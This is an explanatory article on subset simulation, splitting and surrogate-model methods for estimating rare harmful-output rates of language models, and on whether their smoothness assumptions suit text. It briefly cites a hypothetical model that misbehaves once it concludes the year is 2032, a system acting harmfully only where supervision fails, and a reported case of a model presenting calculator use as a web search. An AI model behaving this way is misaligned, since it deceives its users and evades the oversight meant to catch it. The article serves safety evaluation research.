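# Subset simulation for estimating rare harmful outputs of language models, and whether its smoothness assumptions hold for text

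## What a failure rate is and why plain sampling cannot measure a small one

Subset simulation is a statistical method for estimating the probability of a very rare event by writing it as a product of larger probabilities. It comes from structural engineering, where the event might be the collapse of a building under random loads. Since 2026, several research groups have adapted it, or close relatives of it, to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They want to estimate how often a model produces a harmful output when the rate is below one in ten thousand. In engineering, the inputs are usually real numbers, such as a load or a material strength, that can be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Text has no obvious equivalent to these small changes, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

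### Defining the rate

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model still used in research, has 50,257 of them. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, draws one at random, appends it to the text, and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce a different output on each run, unless the user makes the model always take the most probable token (greedy decoding). The model first converts each token to an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, and then transforms these lists through a stack of layers. The list at a given layer for a given input is an activation. Several of the adapted methods use embeddings and activations because they are real-valued, unlike tokens.

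Measuring a failure rate also requires deciding which outputs count as harmful. In practice a judge does this, usually another model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a judge that grades each output 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and they counted grades of 0.75 and above as harmful. The estimate depends on the chosen cut-off and on any mistakes the judge makes.

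With these pieces the failure rate is

p = Pr[ C(y) = 1 ], where x ~ D and y ~ M(· | x).

Here D is the distribution of prompts x, M(· | x) is the model's distribution over outputs y for that prompt, and C is the judge's verdict, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A model has a failure rate only relative to some D, so the same model will have one rate on homework questions and another on questions about toxic chemicals.

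This definition has two sources of randomness, the choice of prompt and the sampling of the output, and studies differ in which they let vary. Wu and Hilton (2024) drew random prompts and decoded greedily in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, so each prompt had one output. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) did the same with larger models in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Angell and colleagues instead fixed the prompt and studied the spread of outputs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) also took this approach in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

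The mathematical difference between randomness in the prompts and randomness in decoding is slight, because the random bits used in decoding can be treated as part of the input, as Hilton (2025) pointed out in the talk *Low probability estimation*. But the resulting failure rates mean different things. A rate of 10⁻⁵ could come from one prompt in 100,000 that fails every time, or from every prompt failing once in 100,000 draws. A developer would repair these quite differently, and a study that used greedy decoding would miss the second kind altogether.

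The diffuse kind does occur. Angell and colleagues gave five safety-trained models 313 openly harmful requests, with no jailbreak (wording designed to get around the safety training). Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 outputs per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful output. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of the outputs judged harmful may be the judge's errors, and one false alarm in 10,000 outputs is enough to add a request to the count, but the gap between greedy decoding and repeated sampling is large for every model.

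### The error of plain sampling

The obvious way to measure p is to draw N independent cases and count the share that fail. Score each case 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. Each score has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so the average of N independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/N. Dividing the standard deviation by the true value gives the relative error:

√(p(1 − p)/N) / p = √((1 − p)/(Np)).

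When p is small, 1 − p is practically 1 and the relative error is about 1/√(Np). The expected number of failures is Np, so precision depends almost entirely on that number. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, and therefore about 100/p queries.

If the failure rate p is 10⁻⁵, estimating it with a relative error of 10% takes 10 million queries. With 100,000 queries, the expected number of failures is one, the relative error is 100%, and there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures. With 10,000 queries, the estimate is still right on average, but about nine runs in ten return exactly zero, and the rest return 10⁻⁴ or more, at least ten times the true rate.

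Engineers know the problem well. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) considers a structure with a failure probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ and repeats the simulation 30 times at each of several budgets. At the small budgets, most of the estimates were zero.

Plain sampling needs many queries but makes few assumptions. The formula does not depend on any property of text, on how close a case came to failing, or on whether similar prompts behave alike. Methods that need fewer queries get the missing information by assuming some structure of this kind.

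### What a clean test allows one to say

Suppose an evaluator runs n queries and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np). That chance drops to 5% when np = −ln 0.05, or about 3. So with 95% confidence, the rate is below about 3/n.

| Failure rate p | Queries to measure p with 10% error | Failure-free queries to show the rate is below p (95%) |
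|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 million | 300,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 1 billion | 30 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 100 billion | 3 billion |

Showing that a rate is below some level thus takes around a thirtieth as many samples as measuring a rate at that level, but that is still too many for the rates in the lower rows. A run with no failures also doesn't show how far below the bound the rate is. As Wu and Hilton note, a sample average that is almost always zero can't be used to distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

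### Why small rates matter

In September 2026 OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's users at 1.2 billion a week. For the number of messages the available figure is older: according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion a day by mid-2025. At that volume a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per message means 25,000 failures a day, and 10⁻⁹ means two or three. A clean test of 10,000 queries, which bounds the rate at 3 × 10⁻⁴, is compatible with 750,000 a day. (All of this supposes that the test prompts resemble the real ones.)

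When even one harmful output is too many, the relevant number is the chance of at least one failure. If n prompts have failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ, that chance is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the aggregate risk in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. If every prompt has the same failure probability p, the aggregate risk reaches 63% after 1/p queries and 95% after 3/p. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. To forecast risk at larger scales, they measured the failure probability of each test prompt, fitted a curve to the ten highest and extended it to larger numbers of prompts. When they used a sample of 900 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of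 their misuse cases.

Wu and Hilton, who did their work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, were less concerned with scale than with inputs that are rare in testing but common later, for instance because an attacker chooses them. Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Changing the dates on a few newspaper articles may not trigger the bad behaviour, because other details will not fit. He suggests randomising many details at once, so that some inputs convincingly resemble 2032, and then estimating the probability of disaster over the whole distribution.

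The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a similar reason for including the problem in the research agenda of its Alignment Project, a research fund. According to AISI's *Probabilistic Methods*, a system that intends to subvert human supervision may act harmfully only in the very rare cases where supervision will predictably fail, and standard benchmarks with small samples cannot measure such cases. AISI asks for new methods on Wu and Hilton's test problems, and asks whether those methods could help determine if a model contains enough information to construct the contexts in which it would behave maliciously. The fund had £27 million for all kinds of alignment research when AISI announced the first grants in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

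This requirement is harder to meet than the one that comes from scale. If the prompt distribution contains no prompts that would make the model fail, the model's failure rate under that distribution is zero, and even a perfect estimate of that rate offers no protection.

### Plain sampling at its best

OpenAI has taken direct sampling about as far as anyone. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. A grader model checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the predicted rate after release. Both the prompts and the outputs vary across the sample.

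OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations and four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attributed this mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and extra queries would not remove that error. On average, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though they were better for most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

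The arithmetic above also limits this method when events are rare. OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Looking for unfamiliar failures is harder, because an auditor may overlook a single case. When Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 items of real GPT-5.4 traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed that their audit would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten such kinds. The lowest rate they could rule out was therefore 2.86 × 10⁻⁵, nearly seven times the 3/n figure for a sample of that size. For rarer risks, they suggest skewing the sample towards misbehaviour and then correcting for the skew.

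### Searching and estimating

Red-teaming, in which people or programs search for prompts that make a model fail, is already routine. Red teams report success rates, which are easily mistaken for failure rates. Suppose an automated attacker breaks a model on 40 of 100 attempts. The attacker wrote those prompts because they seemed likely to work, and refined them when they did not, so the 40% measures how good this attacker is against this model. An ordinary user could meet such a failure one time in a thousand or one in a trillion, and the attacker could still succeed 40 times in either case. Eshra and colleagues' main complaint about automated red-teaming is that it finds extreme failures but loses the probability of the region they come from.

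It is sometimes possible to estimate the probability of a failure without finding an example of one. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton) describes a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code designed to be infeasible to reverse. Nobody can find an input that produces a particular code, but the probability of that code is easy to work out by treating the outputs as random. Harmful behaviour in real models may not have enough known structure for this shortcut. In the paper's experiments on small models, methods that searched for actual failures did better than methods that didn't.

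A search for failures can still estimate their probability if it records how much it changed the probability of each output it samples. Importance sampling does this with weights. It samples from an altered distribution q in which failures are common, and counts each failure y as p(y)/q(y) of a failure, where p is the original distribution. If q makes an output 1,000 times more likely, each appearance of that output counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased as long as q can produce every failure that p can. But if q produces some failures too rarely, most runs miss them and give estimates that are too low, while a run that happens to catch one gives it an enormous weight.

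Another method is to make local moves. Each move starts from a case already in hand, makes a small random change, and accepts or rejects the result by a rule that keeps the cases in their correct proportions over a long run. Wu and Hilton's version picks a random position in the prompt and proposes another token for it. Each move takes little compute and doesn't have to find a near-failure, because it starts at one. For this to help, a small change to a near-failure must fairly often produce another near-failure, and it is not obvious that changing one word of a prompt does.

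## How subset simulation estimates a small probability in stages

Subset simulation uses local moves to approach a rare failure through a series of easier targets. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced it in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001), where one of their examples was a five-storey building in an earthquake. The method needs a score for every case, with higher scores for cases closer to failure. For a building, the score could be the largest movement of the roof, with any movement beyond a fixed limit counting as a failure.

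### Breaking one small probability into larger ones

Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, explains the principle with coin tosses. The probability of getting 17 heads in 17 tosses is about 1 in 131,000, so measuring it by plain sampling would take millions of attempts. But the 17 heads can be reached in stages: first one head, then two in a row, then three, and so on. At each stage, given that all the earlier tosses were heads, the probability that the next one will be too is 1/2, which takes only a hundred or so tosses to measure. Multiplying the 17 stage probabilities gives the probability of 17 heads.

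The same works for any series of events in which each contains the next and the last is failure itself:

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_m | F_{m−1}), with F_m = F.

P(F₂ | F₁) is the share of cases in F₁ that are also in F₂. The formula is exact. Five factors of 0.1 multiply to 10⁻⁵, and 900 independent samples are enough to estimate a probability of 0.1 with a relative error of 10%.

The intermediate events are obvious for coins, but for a building or a language model, nobody knows beforehand which roof movement or degree of harm is exceeded with probability 0.1. It is also unclear how to draw cases already in F₁. Au and Beck's algorithm finds the thresholds as it runs and produces the cases with local moves.

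### The algorithm

The user chooses N, the number of samples per level, and p₀, the share of samples that should pass each threshold, usually 10%. With N = 1,000, the algorithm runs as follows.

1. Draw 1,000 independent cases from the original distribution and score them.
2. Sort the cases by score and put a threshold halfway between the 100th and the 101st. All possible cases above this threshold make up the first level, and its estimated probability is 10% by construction.
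3. Keep the top 100 cases as seeds. Starting from each seed, make nine local moves in a row, and reject any move that leaves the level. The 100 seeds and the 900 new samples together make 1,000 samples from the first level.
4. Sort these 1,000, put a new threshold below their top 100, and repeat step 3 from the new seeds.
5. Stop when at least 10% of the samples in the current level are real failures. If this happens after L thresholds, and n of the N samples are failures, the estimate is p₀ᴸ × n/N.

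If 120 of the 1,000 samples are failures after four thresholds, for example, the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.12 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁵.

The score has to be a fixed function of the input, and the input has to include any random bits used in decoding. Otherwise a sample could pass a threshold by luck and fall below it when scored again.

Most Markov chain methods start from an arbitrary point, so they have to run for a while before their samples follow the right distribution. Subset simulation can skip this stage because the top 100 of 1,000 samples are already a fair sample of the cases above the threshold. Local moves that preserve this distribution then generate new samples that also follow it. But each new sample resembles the one it came from, so the samples are not independent.

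In engineering, the local moves usually act on a list of independent inputs, each following a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Most other continuous distributions can be converted to this form. Au and Beck's move has two parts:

- For each input separately, propose a nearby value. If the new value is more probable than the old one, accept it. If it is less probable, accept it with probability φ(new)/φ(old), where φ is the normal density, and otherwise keep the old value.
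- Put the resulting inputs together and score them. If the score is above the threshold, this is the next sample. If not, stay at the previous sample and count it again.

The acceptance rule ensures that, over a long run, the chain moves from any value a to any value b as often as from b to a. Without this balance, the samples could drift towards improbable inputs just because those score well, and the method would be searching for failures rather than estimating their probability. Only the second part of the rule needs a query, and a candidate rejected by that part uses as many queries as an accepted one.

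Treating the inputs separately matters when there are many of them. The original Metropolis algorithm, from which this one descends, accepts or rejects the whole list at once. The ratio of densities is then a product of perhaps a thousand factors, and almost any sizeable step makes it tiny. A newer move, which Au and Cao (2025), in *Reliability Sensitivity with Response Gradient*, use, avoids the first acceptance test altogether. From the current list x it proposes

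x′ = a·x + √(1 − a²)·z,

where z is a list of fresh standard normal numbers and a lies between 0 and 1. Each entry of x′ has variance a² + (1 − a²) = 1, so the proposal has the right distribution whatever the value of a, and the only remaining test is whether it stays in the level. Au and Cao make the moves smaller as the levels get rarer. With a share of 10%, their rule gives the fresh numbers a weight of 0.63 in the first level and 0.35 in the fourth.

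The chain repeats the same sample when its steps are so large that most candidates fall outside the current level, and it produces near-copies when the steps are too small. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (Zuev, Beck and colleagues, 2011) recommends adjusting the step size until the chain accepts between 30% and 50% of candidates.

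### The error, and a worked example

For level i, with conditional probability pᵢ, the relative error is

δᵢ = √( (1 − pᵢ)(1 + cᵢ) / (N pᵢ) ).

This is the formula for plain sampling with an extra factor, 1 + cᵢ, for the correlation between samples. N correlated samples are worth N/(1 + cᵢ) independent ones. To calculate cᵢ for chains of ten samples, let ρₖ be the correlation between samples k steps apart in whether they pass the next threshold. Then

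cᵢ = 2 × [ 0.9ρ₁ + 0.8ρ₂ + … + 0.1ρ₉ ].

If the samples in a chain are unrelated, cᵢ is 0. If no chain leaves its seed, all the correlations are 1 and cᵢ is 9, so 1,000 samples are only as informative as the 100 seeds. An analyst can estimate cᵢ from the run itself, without extra queries. The formula assumes that separate chains are unrelated. Zuev and colleagues point out that this may be false because the seeds may depend on one another. Two seeds can descend from the same sample one level up.

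The error of the whole estimate is approximately

δ ≈ √( δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₘ² ).

With N = 1,000 and a share of 10% per level, reaching a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ takes five factors of 0.1. The first requires 1,000 queries. Each of the other four requires 900, because the 100 seeds already have scores, so the total is 1,000 + 4 × 900 = 4,600 queries.

The first 1,000 samples are independent, so δ₁² = 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. If c is 2 in the four later levels, each of them contributes 0.009 × 3 = 0.027. The sum is 0.009 + 4 × 0.027 = 0.117, and its square root gives a relative error of 34%. Plain sampling would need about 855,000 queries to match this, 186 times as many.

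| Failure rate | Queries with subset simulation | Relative error if c = 2 | Queries for plain sampling to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,800 | 25% | 16,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 4,600 | 34% | 855,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 6,400 | 41% | 58 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 8,200 | 47% | 4.4 billion |

If the failure is ten times rarer, subset simulation needs 900 more queries and its error grows slightly, while plain sampling needs about ten times as many queries for the same precision. At a rate of 10⁻³, subset simulation reduces the number of queries less than sixfold, which may not justify the extra work. At 10⁻⁵, its error of 34% is fairly large. Reducing that error to 10% requires 11,700 samples per level, or about 54,000 queries, compared with 10 million for plain sampling.

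The value c = 2 is only an illustration, and the error depends heavily on it. In the example, the error would be 21% with independent samples and 61% with chains that never move. Adding up the squares assumes that errors at different levels are unrelated. *Subset sampling method*, in the documentation of the OpenTURNS statistics library, gives an upper bound for the opposite case, where the errors always go in the same direction and add up, to 75% in this example. According to OpenTURNS, the lower figure from adding the squares is often close to the spread that analysts see when they repeat the whole run.

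Zuev tested the method on a problem with a known answer, the probability (about 10⁻¹⁰) that two standard normal numbers add up to more than 9. One run with 9,100 samples gave 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 58% too high. The formula gives an error of 50% for such a run if c is 2, so this result is unremarkable. Plain sampling with the same number of samples would almost certainly have returned zero. In a version with 1,000 inputs instead of two, the average of 100 runs almost coincided with the true curve. Both problems are easy for the method, though, because the score rises steadily in one direction and all the failures lie at the far end.

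The share of 10% is a compromise, because a smaller share means fewer levels but a less precise estimate at each one. For a fixed total number of samples and a fixed c, the squared error is proportional to (1 − p₀)/(p₀(ln p₀)²), which is 1.70 for a share of 10%, 1.54 for 20%, 1.61 for 30% and 4.67 for 1%. Zuev and colleagues conclude that any share from 10% to 30% works about equally well.

Thousands of evaluations are still too many when each one takes hours, as a detailed simulation of a structure can. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) therefore combines subset simulation with a surrogate model.

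### Older and newer versions of the same idea

Researchers in several fields developed this method independently. According to OpenTURNS, it dates back to Kahn and Harris, who in 1951 used what they called splitting to estimate how many particles get through a barrier. When a simulated particle got deep into the barrier, they replaced it with several copies, each carrying a fraction of its weight.

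In 2007 Frédéric Cérou and Arnaud Guyader described adaptive multilevel splitting for random processes that unfold over time. As in subset simulation, the thresholds come from the samples. The algorithm runs many paths, ranks them by the highest score each has reached, and drops the lowest. It replaces the dropped paths with copies of better ones, which then continue with fresh randomness. Some later versions drop only the worst sample at each step, so they move through many small levels instead of a few large ones. With N samples, each of these steps multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N.

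Cérou and colleagues described the idea in terms of sequential Monte Carlo in 2012. A population of samples passes through a series of distributions, each of which is the original distribution restricted to a higher level. At every stage the algorithm gives each sample a weight of 1 if it is above the new threshold and 0 if it is below, copies the survivors until there are N again, and makes local moves from all of them. *Bayesian subset simulation* describes Au and Beck's algorithm in the same way. In practice, subset simulation keeps every point along its chains, while sequential Monte Carlo usually keeps only the end points, but the estimate is the same product of shares in both.

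Mathematicians have proved more about the sequential Monte Carlo version. If the user fixes the thresholds before the run, the estimate is unbiased (right on average over many runs), even though the samples are correlated. Taking the thresholds from the samples introduces a bias, because the same samples set the threshold and serve as seeds. According to OpenTURNS, Au and Beck showed that their estimate is biased and that the bias vanishes as N grows. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N and the random error only in proportion to 1/√N, so the bias matters less in large runs. If all the samples in the worked example were independent, the bias would be at most about 1% per threshold, or 4% in all, compared with a random error of 21%.

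The estimate is also consistent, meaning that it converges to the true failure rate as N increases, provided that the local moves can eventually reach every part of each level. Consistency does not establish how large N must be for a good estimate, and, as with plain sampling, an unbiased estimate can still be far too low in most runs.

Researchers applied the method to image classifiers before language models. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2019), Stefan Webb and colleagues used adaptive multilevel splitting to estimate how often a small random change to an image makes a classifier mislabel it. Their score compared the network's output for the correct label with its highest output for any wrong one. The score and each pixel were real numbers, which made the problem similar to those in engineering. For language models, Eshra and colleagues kept Au and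 Beck's seeds, input-by-input moves and final formula. One of their scores was the length of the response in tokens, and very long responses counted as failures.

### What the method assumes

The algorithm never uses a derivative of the score. Zuev and colleagues stress that it needs no information about a system beyond the outputs it gives for chosen inputs. It uses scores only to sort samples and compare them with a threshold, so stretching or squeezing the scale hardly affects the run as long as the order stays the same. The score may have jumps and sharp corners. When people say that subset simulation needs "smoothness", this is shorthand for four conditions:

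- **A score that orders cases by closeness to failure.** Cases with higher scores must be better starting points for reaching failure.
- **Few ties.** If hundreds of samples share one score, no threshold separates the top 10% from the rest, and the share that passes can no longer be taken for granted.
- **Local moves that explore each level.** Enough moves must stay inside the level, and they must go far enough to produce samples that differ from the seeds.
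- **No important failure region cut off from the high-scoring samples.** The samples that pass the early thresholds must lead to all the regions that contribute much to the failure rate.

The coin tosses show that the inputs do not have to be continuous. The method works if the score is the number of heads before the first tail and a local move tosses one randomly chosen coin again. Many samples tie, so the user has to put the thresholds between the whole-number scores and count the share of samples that passes each one. But if the score is 1 for 17 heads and 0 for everything else, with the same coins and local moves, every sample scores 0 until one succeeds by luck, and the method is no better than plain sampling. A judge that labels a language model's outputs only "harmful" or "harmless" would therefore be a problem even if prompts were continuous.

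Some violations are easier to notice than others. Ties are visible in the list of scores. If the local moves explore badly, the acceptance rate is usually very low or the correlation c is high. A failure region that the run misses may leave no trace, because the run contains no samples from it.

### When the score leads away from the main failures

Breitung (2019), in *The geometry of limit state function graphs and subset simulation*, argued that the method relies on unstated assumptions about the shape of the failure region, and constructed counterexamples. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, use two such functions as tests.

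One has two independent standard normal inputs, x₁ and x₂. The distance to failure is the smaller of g₁ and g₂, where

g₁ = 0.85 − 0.1x₁ if x₁ ≤ 3.5, and 4 − x₁ if x₁ > 3.5;
g₂ = 2.3 − x₂ if x₂ ≤ 2, and 0.5 − 0.1x₂ if x₂ > 2.

The system fails when this distance is zero or less, which happens if x₁ is at least 4 or x₂ is at least 5. A standard normal number exceeds 4 about 110 times as often as it exceeds 5, so almost all failures come from x₁. But as x₁ increases, the distance falls very slowly until x₁ passes 3.5, then quickly. As x₂ increases, the distance falls quickly until x₂ reaches 2, then slowly. Ordinary samples with a high x₂ therefore seem closest to failure, although they lead toward the rarer kind.

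In a run with 1,000 samples per level and a share of 10%, cases pass the first threshold if x₁ is above about 1.65 or x₂ is above about 1.6, and roughly half the survivors come from each side. Passing the second threshold requires an x₂ of only 2.33 or an x₁ of 3.73. On average, only one of the 1,000 samples in the first level passes because of its x₁. Even if the samples were independent, about 39% of runs would have no such sample, and correlation makes this more likely. Such a run will usually continue towards x₂ = 5 and report a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁷, roughly a hundredth of the true rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

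The output of such a run looks normal. At each threshold, 10% of the samples pass, the moves are accepted at the usual rate, and the algorithm stops when it has found plenty of failures. With c = 2, the error formula would give about 39%. The formula measures random variation among the samples the run found, so it does not account for the failures the run missed.

Repeating the run can reveal that some runs missed the main failure region. Kinnear and DiazDelaO applied a close relative of subset simulation, which uses gradual weights instead of hard thresholds, to this function 100 times. The estimates fell into two groups, depending on whether the run reached the main failure region. An analyst who saw this split would know that something was wrong, but it can't be seen from a single run.

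Repeating the run helps little on the other function, which Kinnear and DiazDelaO call the meatball function. It has two very safe regions, one on each side of the typical inputs, and the most probable failures lie beyond one of them. A sample's score would drop if it crossed that safe region, and the algorithm rejects moves that fall below the threshold, so samples take another route and find less probable failures. According to Kinnear and DiazDelaO, very few random starting points lead to the most probable failures, so most runs will have the same error and give similar results.

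Both functions have continuous inputs and a continuous score, and the meatball function is smooth in the strict mathematical sense: it has derivatives of every order. Mathematical smoothness is therefore not enough for subset simulation to work, and the coin example shows that it isn't necessary either.

It is less clear how common such cases are in practice. OpenTURNS lists the ability to handle several failure regions among the method's strengths, while Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, warn that samplers of this type can lack diversity and miss some of the regions. Both can be right, because several failure regions cause no problem if enough of the early high scorers lead to each one, a condition that Breitung's examples are built to violate. Researchers still treat the problem as open, and Kanjilal and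 Bect (2026) describe failure regions with several dominant parts as a prominent challenge.

The proposed repairs use extra queries to search more places. Helal and Elvira draw from many sampling distributions at once and adjust them during the run, so that the samples don't all come from one promising region. Kinnear and DiazDelaO, who earlier proposed a remedy for poorly exploring chains in *Branching Subset Simulation* (2022), now test whether two samples belong to the same region by scoring the point halfway between them. If that point scores lower than both samples, a valley separates them, and the algorithm assigns them to different regions. This works well for loads and material strengths, but two prompts have no obvious halfway point. OpenTURNS recommends using what is known about the system's physical behaviour to avoid large errors. An engineer can often list the ways a bridge might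 collapse, but nobody has a comparable list for a language model.

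## How a surrogate model saves queries, and the smoothness it assumes

Even the 4,600 queries in the worked example of subset simulation are too many if each one takes an hour of simulation or needs a person to grade the answer. A surrogate model reduces the number of queries by predicting the scores of untried inputs from the scores of earlier ones. The algorithm can make its local moves using these predictions, which take almost no compute, and keep the real queries for inputs where the prediction might be wrong. Predicting the score of an untried input requires an assumption about how scores vary between inputs. The usual surrogates assume that scores vary smoothly, which subset simulation itself does not require.

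### Gaussian processes

The most common surrogate in this field is a Gaussian process. It treats the score as an unknown function and assumes that the scores at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The user supplies a covariance function k(x, x′), which sets how closely the scores at two inputs x and x′ go together. After n queries, the ordinary rules for normal distributions give a prediction for any other input x, with mean and variance

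μₙ(x) = kₓᵀ K⁻¹ y

σₙ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ K⁻¹ kₓ.

Here y is the list of observed scores, K is the table of covariances between the n queried inputs, and kₓ lists the covariances between x and each of them. (These formulas assume an average score of zero before any queries. With a different average, one subtracts it first and adds it back afterwards.) The mean is a weighted combination of the observed scores. The variance is close to zero beside a queried input and rises to k(x, x) far from all of them. The predicted probability that x passes a threshold u is then

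gₙ(x) = Φ((μₙ(x) − u)/σₙ(x)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Smoothness enters through k. A popular choice, the Matérn function with regularity 5/2, depends only on the distance r between two inputs:

k(r) = s² (1 + √5 r/ℓ + 5r²/(3ℓ²)) e^(−√5 r/ℓ).

The number s is the typical size of the variation in scores, and ℓ is the length scale. The scores of two inputs have a correlation of 0.83 when the inputs are half a length scale apart, 0.52 at one length scale, and 0.14 at two. Functions that follow this model can bend, but they have no jumps or sharp corners. The algorithm normally picks the values of s and ℓ that make the observed scores most probable.

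### Bayesian subset simulation

In *Bayesian subset simulation*, Julien Bect, Ling Li and Emmanuel Vazquez built a Gaussian process into every stage of the method. Their algorithm leaves most inputs unscored, so it counts each input towards a level in proportion to g, the input's predicted probability of passing that level.

A run starts with a few queries spread over the input space, five for each input variable, and a large population of samples that it does not query. Each stage then has three parts:

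1. Set the new threshold so that the ratio of new to old passing probabilities averages 10% over the population.
2. Query the real system at the input that should most reduce the expected share of misclassified inputs. Refit the surrogate, adjust the threshold and repeat. With 1,000 samples, an intermediate stage ends when the expected number of misclassified samples is below about 50.
3. Reweight the samples by the ratio of new to old passing probabilities, copy the heavier ones and make local moves, all with the surrogate alone.

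An input's chance of misclassification is the smaller of g and 1 − g, so it is greatest where passing and failing are equally likely. The queries therefore concentrate near the current threshold. The final estimate is the product of the average ratios, and it depends on the real system only through the surrogate.

Bect, Li and Vazquez tested subset simulation with a surrogate model on a standard function with two inputs and a failure probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁹. One run with 1,000 samples used 61 queries: 10 to start, 23 over eight intermediate stages and 28 in the last stage. Ordinary subset simulation with the same number of samples would use 8,200. One hundred runs with 8,000 samples each averaged 63.2 queries, with an error of about 10%. If each query took one second, one of these runs would take about three minutes, including two for the surrogate's own calculations. Ordinary subset simulation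 would take about 19 hours to reach similar accuracy because it would need roughly a thousand times as many queries.

Bect, Li and Vazquez attribute the rapid fall in error to the smoothness of the score. Their first test function is the smallest of four simple expressions, so it has creases where they meet but no jumps, and the creases did no harm. The other two test problems, a loaded beam with two inputs and an oscillator with six, have similarly well-behaved formulas.

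### When the score jumps

Suppose the only input is a number x, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. Any score above 1 is a failure. The true score is 0.2 everywhere except between 0.49 and 0.51, where it jumps to 1.5, so the failure rate is 2%.

The surrogate has two observations, both scores of 0.2, at x = 0.4 and x = 0.6. Let its length scale and s both be 1. At x = 0.5, the formulas give a predicted score of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.02. But x = 0.5 is a failure, even though the failure threshold is 39 standard deviations above the prediction.

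Nothing in the run would correct this, because the algorithm queries inputs that it calculates it might have misclassified, and x = 0.5 is not one of them. Bect, Li and Vazquez advise checking the fitted values of s and ℓ by cross-validation, which predicts each observed score from the others. That would not reveal the error here, because all the observed scores are the same and every prediction would be nearly right. The standard deviation would not reveal it either, because for a given covariance function it depends only on where the queries were, not on the scores they returned. By contrast, plain sampling with 1,000 queries would hit the failures about 20 times.

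A shorter length scale would avoid the mistake because it assumes less smoothness. With ℓ = 0.05, the prediction at x = 0.5 is 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.98, which leaves a 17% chance of failure and makes the point worth a query. But each query then gives little information about inputs more than 0.1 away, so the algorithm needs many more queries, and the number multiplies with each additional input variable.

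Most surrogate methods work only if the real function is continuous and smooth, according to *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023). Their error bars depend on the same condition. For example, the credible intervals for failure probabilities in *Algorithms and Scientific Software for Quasi-Monte Carlo, Fast Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) assume that the simulated system behaves like a draw from a Gaussian process.

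A surrogate that is accurate on average can also give a bad estimate. Li and Xiu proved in 2010 that sampling from the surrogate alone can mislead however accurate it is, as *Efficient failure probability calculation through mesh refinement* (2015) recounts. A tiny error can put an input on the wrong side of the threshold, and when failures are rare, a few such inputs can make up much of the failure probability. Li and Xiu therefore query the real system whenever a predicted score falls within a buffer zone around the threshold. This handles small errors near the threshold, but the result depends on the width of the zone, as *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026) points out. In the example above, the zone would have to include almost every input to catch the jump.

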